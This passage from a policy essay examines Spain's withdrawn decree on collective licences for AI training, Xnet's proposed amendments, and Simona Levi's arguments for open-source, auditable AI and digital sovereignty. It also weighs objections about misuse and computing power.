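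In Xnet's version, the society has to handle the request within 30 days and charge a proportionate price. If it still asked the foundation for €300,000, the foundation could argue that the licence didn't meet the conditions of Article 1, and the ministry could consider the price before issuing the certificate. The licence might not arrive any sooner, though, because after receiving the certificate the society would have to wait 30 working days, about six weeks, instead of two. So the 30-day deadline cannot cover the whole process, and Xnet's text doesn't explain which part it covers.

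Fourteen months later, the foundation has published the model and thousands of people have downloaded it. A novelist who never joined the society finds out and objects. Under the government's draft, her objection is in time, and the foundation has ten working days to "exclude" her books. It can delete its copies of them, but it cannot recall the downloaded models. The draft does not specify whether deleting the copies is enough or whether the foundation must retrain its own model. This uncertainty is worse for an open developer than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and can replace it.

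Under Xnet's version, her 30 days ended long ago. The foundation can keep using her books, and she is entitled to a share of the fee unless she refuses it. Neither text settles what happens to the model when the licence expires after three years.

The large company would get the same security, since its licence would also survive late objections and the society would also have to process its request. Only the tariff clause favours the foundation over the company. Most of Xnet's amendments are industry-friendly in the sense used earlier for the AI Act, because they make training easier and give authors less time to refuse. They fit the title of a post Xnet published before the 2024 European elections, which calls for transparency in AI but "no privileges for copyright". They also fit Xnet's origins in campaigning against collecting societies, although they would have given those societies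 a new product to sell.

### Authors, researchers and the end of the decree

Authors' organisations had taken a very different position before the draft appeared. LoQueSomos' *Manifiesto mundo cultura ante la IA* (October 2024), a manifesto from the culture sector, demands authorisation before anyone uses a work at any stage of building an AI system. It also rejects the view that the data-mining exceptions cover AI training at all. From that position, the decree gives authors only a right to complain in place of the right to be asked for permission. Xnet's version would have weakened even that right, so it addressed authors' concerns about money much better than their concerns about control.

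The government replied in the draft's preamble that authors earn nothing when developers use their works under the exception, and that licences would bring these authors into the "value chain". This is a fair argument for writers who would accept payment, but it does not help those who object to the use at any price.

Researchers objected to the draft for the opposite reason. In its reply to the consultation, *Contribucion de la Alianza Europea por la Excelencia en Investigacion* (2024), the European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE) asked Spain to defend Article 67 as it stood. It warned of a "de facto" opt-in system and of different rules in different EU countries. The draft said it left copyright exceptions untouched, so the danger was practical rather than legal. Once a collecting society sells a licence for AI training, a cautious university or start-up may buy it for works it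 could have used for free, and owners have more reason to reserve their rights. Xnet also wanted to protect non-commercial developers, but it sought a lower price for them, while EARE wanted to protect the free use they already had. EARE's approach was better for a non-profit working mainly with material whose owners had not opted out, though Xnet's would have helped more with recent books and music, where opt-outs are common.

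The Ministry of Culture reportedly withdrew the draft in early 2025, after opposition from the culture sector. Legal scholars continued to discuss the idea. Vázquez Esteban (2025) examined it in *Inteligencia artificial y licencias colectivas ampliadas de derechos de autor*, in the context of lawsuits over AI training in many countries. Without the decree, a developer in Spain must still rely on Article 67 or negotiate with the owners who have opted out, and there is no licence to which Xnet's discount for non-profit developers could apply.

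## Democratic control and open-source AI: Levi's essays and interviews

Xnet's proposed discount for open-source developers reflects Levi's view, held long before the AI boom, that people should be able to check what powerful institutions do instead of having to trust them. In *Entrevista a Simona Levi, activista i fundadora d'Xnet* (2018), she told Fortuny that the internet lets citizens watch their representatives closely, so the relationship no longer has to be "an act of faith". She also thought the worst mistake would be to treat technology as a cure-all that solves problems with algorithms. She has since applied the same principle to software and, more recently, to AI.

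### Public code, 2021 to 2024

Levi wrote *Proposal for a Sovereign and Democratic Digitalisation of Europe* (2021) for David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament. The report is mostly about ordinary things such as internet access, file storage, email and browsing. Levi argues that Europe has built its digital life on the products of a few large companies, whose code outsiders cannot inspect.

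Levi gives a shorter version of this argument in *Drets humans i societat digital*. Digitalisation is "sovereign", she argues, if each person can directly control what happens to their data and the content they create. People can only know they have this control if someone can find out what the software does, so the source code must be open for anyone to audit. Levi concludes that only free software, which anyone may read, change and reuse, qualifies.

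That conclusion does not quite follow. A company could let independent auditors read its code without letting anyone copy it. It could also publish its code and run a different version on its servers. Levi's answer to the second problem is that the user or the public body must also control the servers.

She proposed that the EU develop public code for essential services, starting with the school software from Barcelona. She also proposed that it build a peer-to-peer email system, in which messages don't pass through a central company, and rescue the Firefox browser, which gets 88% of its income from a deal with its competitor Google. Levi holds institutions responsible rather than citizens, who may have no alternative to closed software. In her view, a public body that makes people use it violates their rights every day.

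Sassoli died in January 2022, before he could present the report, and Levi presented it in the Parliament on 31 May 2023. The programme that Xnet (2023) announced for its event also included Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, with the group's report on Big Tech's efforts to weaken the AI Act.

Levi's 2024 book, *Digitalización democrática*, develops the same programme. In *Reseña/Review*, published in the journal *Teknokultura*, Wegrzyn (2026) summarises the book as arguing that most of the EU rules needed to help small firms and protect privacy already exist, but governments do not apply them. In Levi's words, "what is missing is political will". The review covers all five chapters without mentioning AI. The book's argument is about who controls digital infrastructure, and Levi applied it to AI in later interviews.

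In September 2024, Levi told La Marea (*Simona Levi*) that when humans discovered fire, somebody must have warned that everything would burn. She thought it was crazy to demonise AI and wanted people to make it serve everyone instead of trying to ban it. The comparison supports her less than she seems to think, because cities responded to fire with building codes.

Levi made her clearest remarks on AI law in *Els governs aspiren a regular internet* (Palà, 2024), a conversation with Raül Romeva, a former Catalan foreign minister, that Palà moderated in December 2024. Asked how AI could be regulated, Levi said she was totally in favour of AI, which could let everyone work less. She wanted to see whether AI businesses were obeying existing laws rather than make new ones. She thought they were not, because the large companies were already violating people's privacy. She said AI needed to be open-source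 and auditable. She didn't mention the AI Act, which had been in force for four months.

Levi added that regulation was good, but that too much of it could limit the spread of more open tools. Her example was the EU's data-protection law, which she admires. Schools ask families every year for permission to photograph their children, although asking once would be enough, and she blames the institutions for this, not the law. Romeva agreed that over-regulation can destroy trust, but he thought AI would have to be regulated sooner or later, especially since the lack of rules always benefits the same people.

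### DeepSeek and the open letter

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. Its last round of training had cost only $5.6 million, although the full cost was secret, according to an article by the economist Cecilia Rikap published by the Brazilian institute IHU (2025). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to La Marea's *La paradoja de DeepSeek*.

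Levi's essay "DeepSeek y los tapones de plástico" ("DeepSeek and the plastic caps") dates from 5 February. According to the summary Xnet published with it, she argues that open-source communities and civil society can defeat monopolies, and that the EU is the best place from which to fight them. The caps probably allude to a joke of the time, in which America had ChatGPT, China had DeepSeek and Europe had a law requiring caps to stay attached to plastic bottles.

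DeepSeek is imperfect evidence for this argument. It is a company, not a civil-society project, and Real Instituto Elcano's *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0* (2025) describes it as not completely separate from the Chinese state. It also did not publish R1's training data, so outsiders could run the model but could not check what it had learned from. But R1 showed that a fairly small company could challenge the leaders and let everyone else build on the result. In *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French institute IFRI, Pajot (2025) was more cautious, calling the model an optimisation of existing technology and doubting the company's figures. Pajot also thought Europe could find its own path by backing open innovation, which is close to Levi's view.

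At a Barcelona book fair that year, Levi made a different argument for AI, saying that it helps ordinary people build digital systems they control. She compared this to driving well without understanding mechanics, according to Accent Obert's *Speaking badly of the internet is forbidden at Xnet* (2025). The comparison is odd because she wants all code open to inspection, though drivers do benefit when other people can inspect the engine.

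Xnet's *Open letter* (2025), dated 13 November, is about using open-source AI to advance digital sovereignty. It is a joint text, which Xnet files under its work with national and international networks, so it is better evidence of Xnet's public position than of Levi's own views.

### Do people trust AI too much?

Levi's fullest piece on AI is an essay that she published through Xnet on 17 September 2026, *No es la IA* (2026). The full title means "It isn't AI: it's submission to authority". She argues as follows:

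1. In every profession, most people are not up to their job. Levi calls this "Sturgeon's revelation", after the saying that 90% of everything is rubbish, and she includes activists.
2. Society nevertheless teaches people to trust anyone who is presented as an authority.
3. People now extend this habit to AI, as if it were one more authority.
4. The complaint that "people trust AI too much" therefore blames the wrong thing. Levi calls it a fable of the technophobic narrative, which deprives people of their agency online.
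5. The remedy is to verify advice before acting on it, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

Her evidence comes from her own experience. She spent three years seeing doctors about two common ailments, found the solutions by studying, and only then met good doctors who confirmed and refined them. In the Bankia case, most of the lawyers her group relied on did their work badly, and the activists had to learn the law themselves. She mentions politicians only briefly, as people whose followers stop questioning them. Later, she injured herself playing sport, and on the way to the doctor she asked ChatGPT what to do. The doctor explained nothing, so she followed ChatGPT's instructions, admitting that this "is a problem". She would rather see a good doctor than use an AI, but would choose the AI if the doctor were bad and arrogant.

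The 90% figure is a saying, not a measurement. She links it to the Pareto principle, the idea that a small share of causes often produces most of the effects, but that is a different claim from most people being incompetent. The argument requires only that experts are often wrong and that people often believe them anyway, and both are plainly true.

The essay is a good argument against keeping people away from AI. Someone with a bad doctor or a year-long waiting list may have nothing better than a chatbot, so a ban on medical answers would hurt them. But the essay barely weakens the case for regulating AI, and its comparison with doctors strengthens that case. Patients can't check most of what a doctor does, so countries license doctors, require them to keep records and let patients sue. If AI is another authority, it is reasonable to want similar safeguards for it.

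Levi's remedy also takes more time and skill than many people have. Her research took three years, and she doesn't explain how she checked ChatGPT's advice about her injury before following it. Rejected job applicants can't verify anything, because they never see the software that ranked them. They need a law that requires employers to explain their decisions, or an authority that can inspect the system.

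The AI Act already addresses the habit Levi describes. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty is based on the assumption that a system's design can make blind trust more or less likely. Levi overlooks this in her essay by attributing the whole problem to the user's upbringing. A chatbot that cites its sources is easier to verify than one that answers confidently without them. Still, her emphasis on people's ability to check is a reason to regret that the omnibus weakened companies' duty to teach their staff about AI. She has made no known comment on that change.

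### What Levi wants from regulation

In November 2026 Levi told Coronado Nadal (2026), in *Simona Levi*, an interview for Catalunya Metropolitana, that AI technologies have risks and potential, and that "the only answer is more democracy". By this she means that more people should be able to monitor AI, have access to it and benefit from it, and that society should decide what limits to impose. So Levi is not against limits on AI as such. Her interviews and essays give a fairly detailed idea of whom she would bind:

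| Who | What Levi wants |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Obey existing privacy law; stop using personal data to build profiles; make algorithms transparent; stop training recommendation algorithms to favour hateful content |
| Parties, media, platforms and influencers with many followers | Verify the information they spread, or face penalties |
| Public bodies | Use auditable software on servers they control; divide contracts so that small firms can compete |
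| Developers of open tools | Avoid regulation so heavy that it limits such tools |
| Ordinary people | Keep their freedom of expression; control their own data |

Some of this would require new laws, although she prefers enforcing existing ones. EU data-protection law restricts profiling but doesn't ban it, and the AI Act classes many systems that profile people as high-risk but still lets companies sell them. A complete ban would be much stricter and could outlaw ordinary credit scoring. Romeva told her in their conversation that prohibiting such uses of data would be complicated and might even be counterproductive. She seems to want enforcement first, and then a few strict bans aimed at the business of collecting data.

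The AI Act doesn't apply to free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency duties. Providers of open general-purpose models also don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation unless the model carries systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. Levi isn't known to have said whether she considers these exemptions sufficient.

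Levi's plans for public spending are more developed than her plans for AI law. On her principles, a Catalan town council that wanted an assistant to help residents apply for housing aid would choose an open model over the easier option of a package from Microsoft or Google. It would divide the work into several small contracts, perhaps one for hosting the model on a server the council controls and another for adapting it to Catalan and the local rules. The resulting code would be public, so the next town could reuse it and any company could sell services based on it. Levi's template for this is WordPress, whose code is free while companies earn money by managing websites.

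The council would find the assistant harder to audit than an ordinary program. A programmer can read the code of a booking system and see what it does. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read these to learn whether it gives single mothers worse advice. Open weights let independent researchers test the model as much as they like without asking the company. The council would need to pay for that testing, though the phrase "open-source and auditable" makes it sound automatic.

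Maintenance is also a problem, as Levi knows from the school project. Xnet was about to seek bids for a version to serve 50 more centres when a change of government stopped the funding, she told The Urban Activist in *She Took the Web Back at Schools*. Levi sees this as a failure of political support. A cautious council might see it as a reason to buy from Microsoft, which would outlast a change of government. The best reply is that Microsoft can raise its prices or discontinue a product, while another firm can take over open code. But someone still has to pay that firm, which is why Levi wants governments and companies across Europe to maintain the code together.

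### Objections to open-source AI

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off a user who is writing malware and fix a safeguard that fails. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy offline and retrain it to remove the safeguards. No authority can recall those copies, which was also a problem for the novelist who objected too late to an open model's use of her books.

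Levi hasn't directly answered this objection in any known text. She came closest when defending the internet in her conversation with Romeva, where she pointed out that the printing press produced *Mein Kampf* but also helped people escape ignorance. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a book can explain how to do something harmful but a model can do some of the work.

A better reply is that public services rarely need the most dangerous abilities; a housing assistant, for example, doesn't need to be good at hacking computers. One can therefore support open models for councils and schools while opposing the release of the most capable ones, at least until developers know how to make them safe. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk are broadly consistent with this position, since an open licence does not exempt a provider from them. However, the gap between the two kinds of model is shrinking.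 In *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al código abierto* (July 2026), Dans describes open alternatives that work almost as well as closed models. This helps the council but also makes misuse a more serious problem.

Computing power is a weak point in Levi's claim that open source can defeat monopolies. A council might download a model for free but run it on servers rented from Amazon with Nvidia's chips, then wait for a large company to train the next version. The essay "Abierto (para las empresas)", in Virus Editorial's *La plantación y la computadora* (2025), argues that openness alone does not disperse Big Tech's power, and that companies also use it as marketing. Dans writes that China seems to have understood that giving away one layer of the technology can be the best way to control what others build on it.

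DeepSeek's low training cost is only a partial answer, because the $5.6 million covered one round of training and not the staff, the earlier experiments or the chips. Running a model is much cheaper than training one, though, and a council that controls its own copy can change hosts or keep using the old version if the developer stops publishing. Open source therefore reduces dependence on a particular supplier, but it doesn't give Europe the means to train its own leading models, which would require far more public money than a school project. Linux Foundation Europe's *Open Source AI* mentions a €109 billion plan for computing infrastructure that President Macron had announced, and argues that investment should support open models, software and data. The foundation's work is promoting open source, but the argument is sensible, because taxpayers should be able to use the results of computing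 they pay for.

Critics usually complain that European rules slow down European firms while American and Chinese firms pull ahead. Real Instituto Elcano, a Spanish think tank, wrote in 2025 that Europe's attempt to lead through regulation was working less well because the large platforms did not want to apply the AI Act outside the EU. Compliance also costs a firm of ten people proportionally more than a firm of 10,000. Levi partly agrees with the critics, warning that too much regulation can limit open tools.

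Levi thinks a shortage of public contracts is a bigger problem. She argues that two EU directives from 2014 oblige authorities to divide contracts into small lots, and that authorities routinely ignore them. This overstates the law. The main directive lets an authority keep a contract whole if it explains why, although Spanish law makes division the normal rule. She also cites Commission data showing that in most EU countries less than half of public purchasing reaches small and medium-sized firms. The data don't prove that undivided contracts are the cause, since small firms may not bid or may make worse offers.

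Her complaint about free products is stronger. When a large company offers a school free software, the school can adopt it without a tender, and a small local firm can't undercut a price of zero. Levi calls this dumping and says the public gives up its data in return. Relaxing the AI Act would not prevent this practice.

Her distinction between good laws and bad implementation is less convincing as a defence of European rules. If schools and town halls predictably turn a law into pointless forms, lawmakers should have anticipated that. The same schools and town halls will have to apply the AI Act, and they are likely to be just as cautious unless someone tells them clearly what they don't have to do.

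Politicians increasingly share Levi's worry about dependence on foreign technology. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on it by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions, and was particularly concerned about AI and cloud services, according to the Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*. But making Europe more autonomous doesn't necessarily give individuals more control over the technology they use. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, observed in 2026 that the Commission presented even its open-source strategy mainly as a way to strengthen Europe's autonomy, and had a less developed idea of how critical digital systems should be governed. If a French company replaced Google in a Barcelona school and kept its code secret, Europe would be more autonomous, but families still couldn't check what the software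 did with their children's data.
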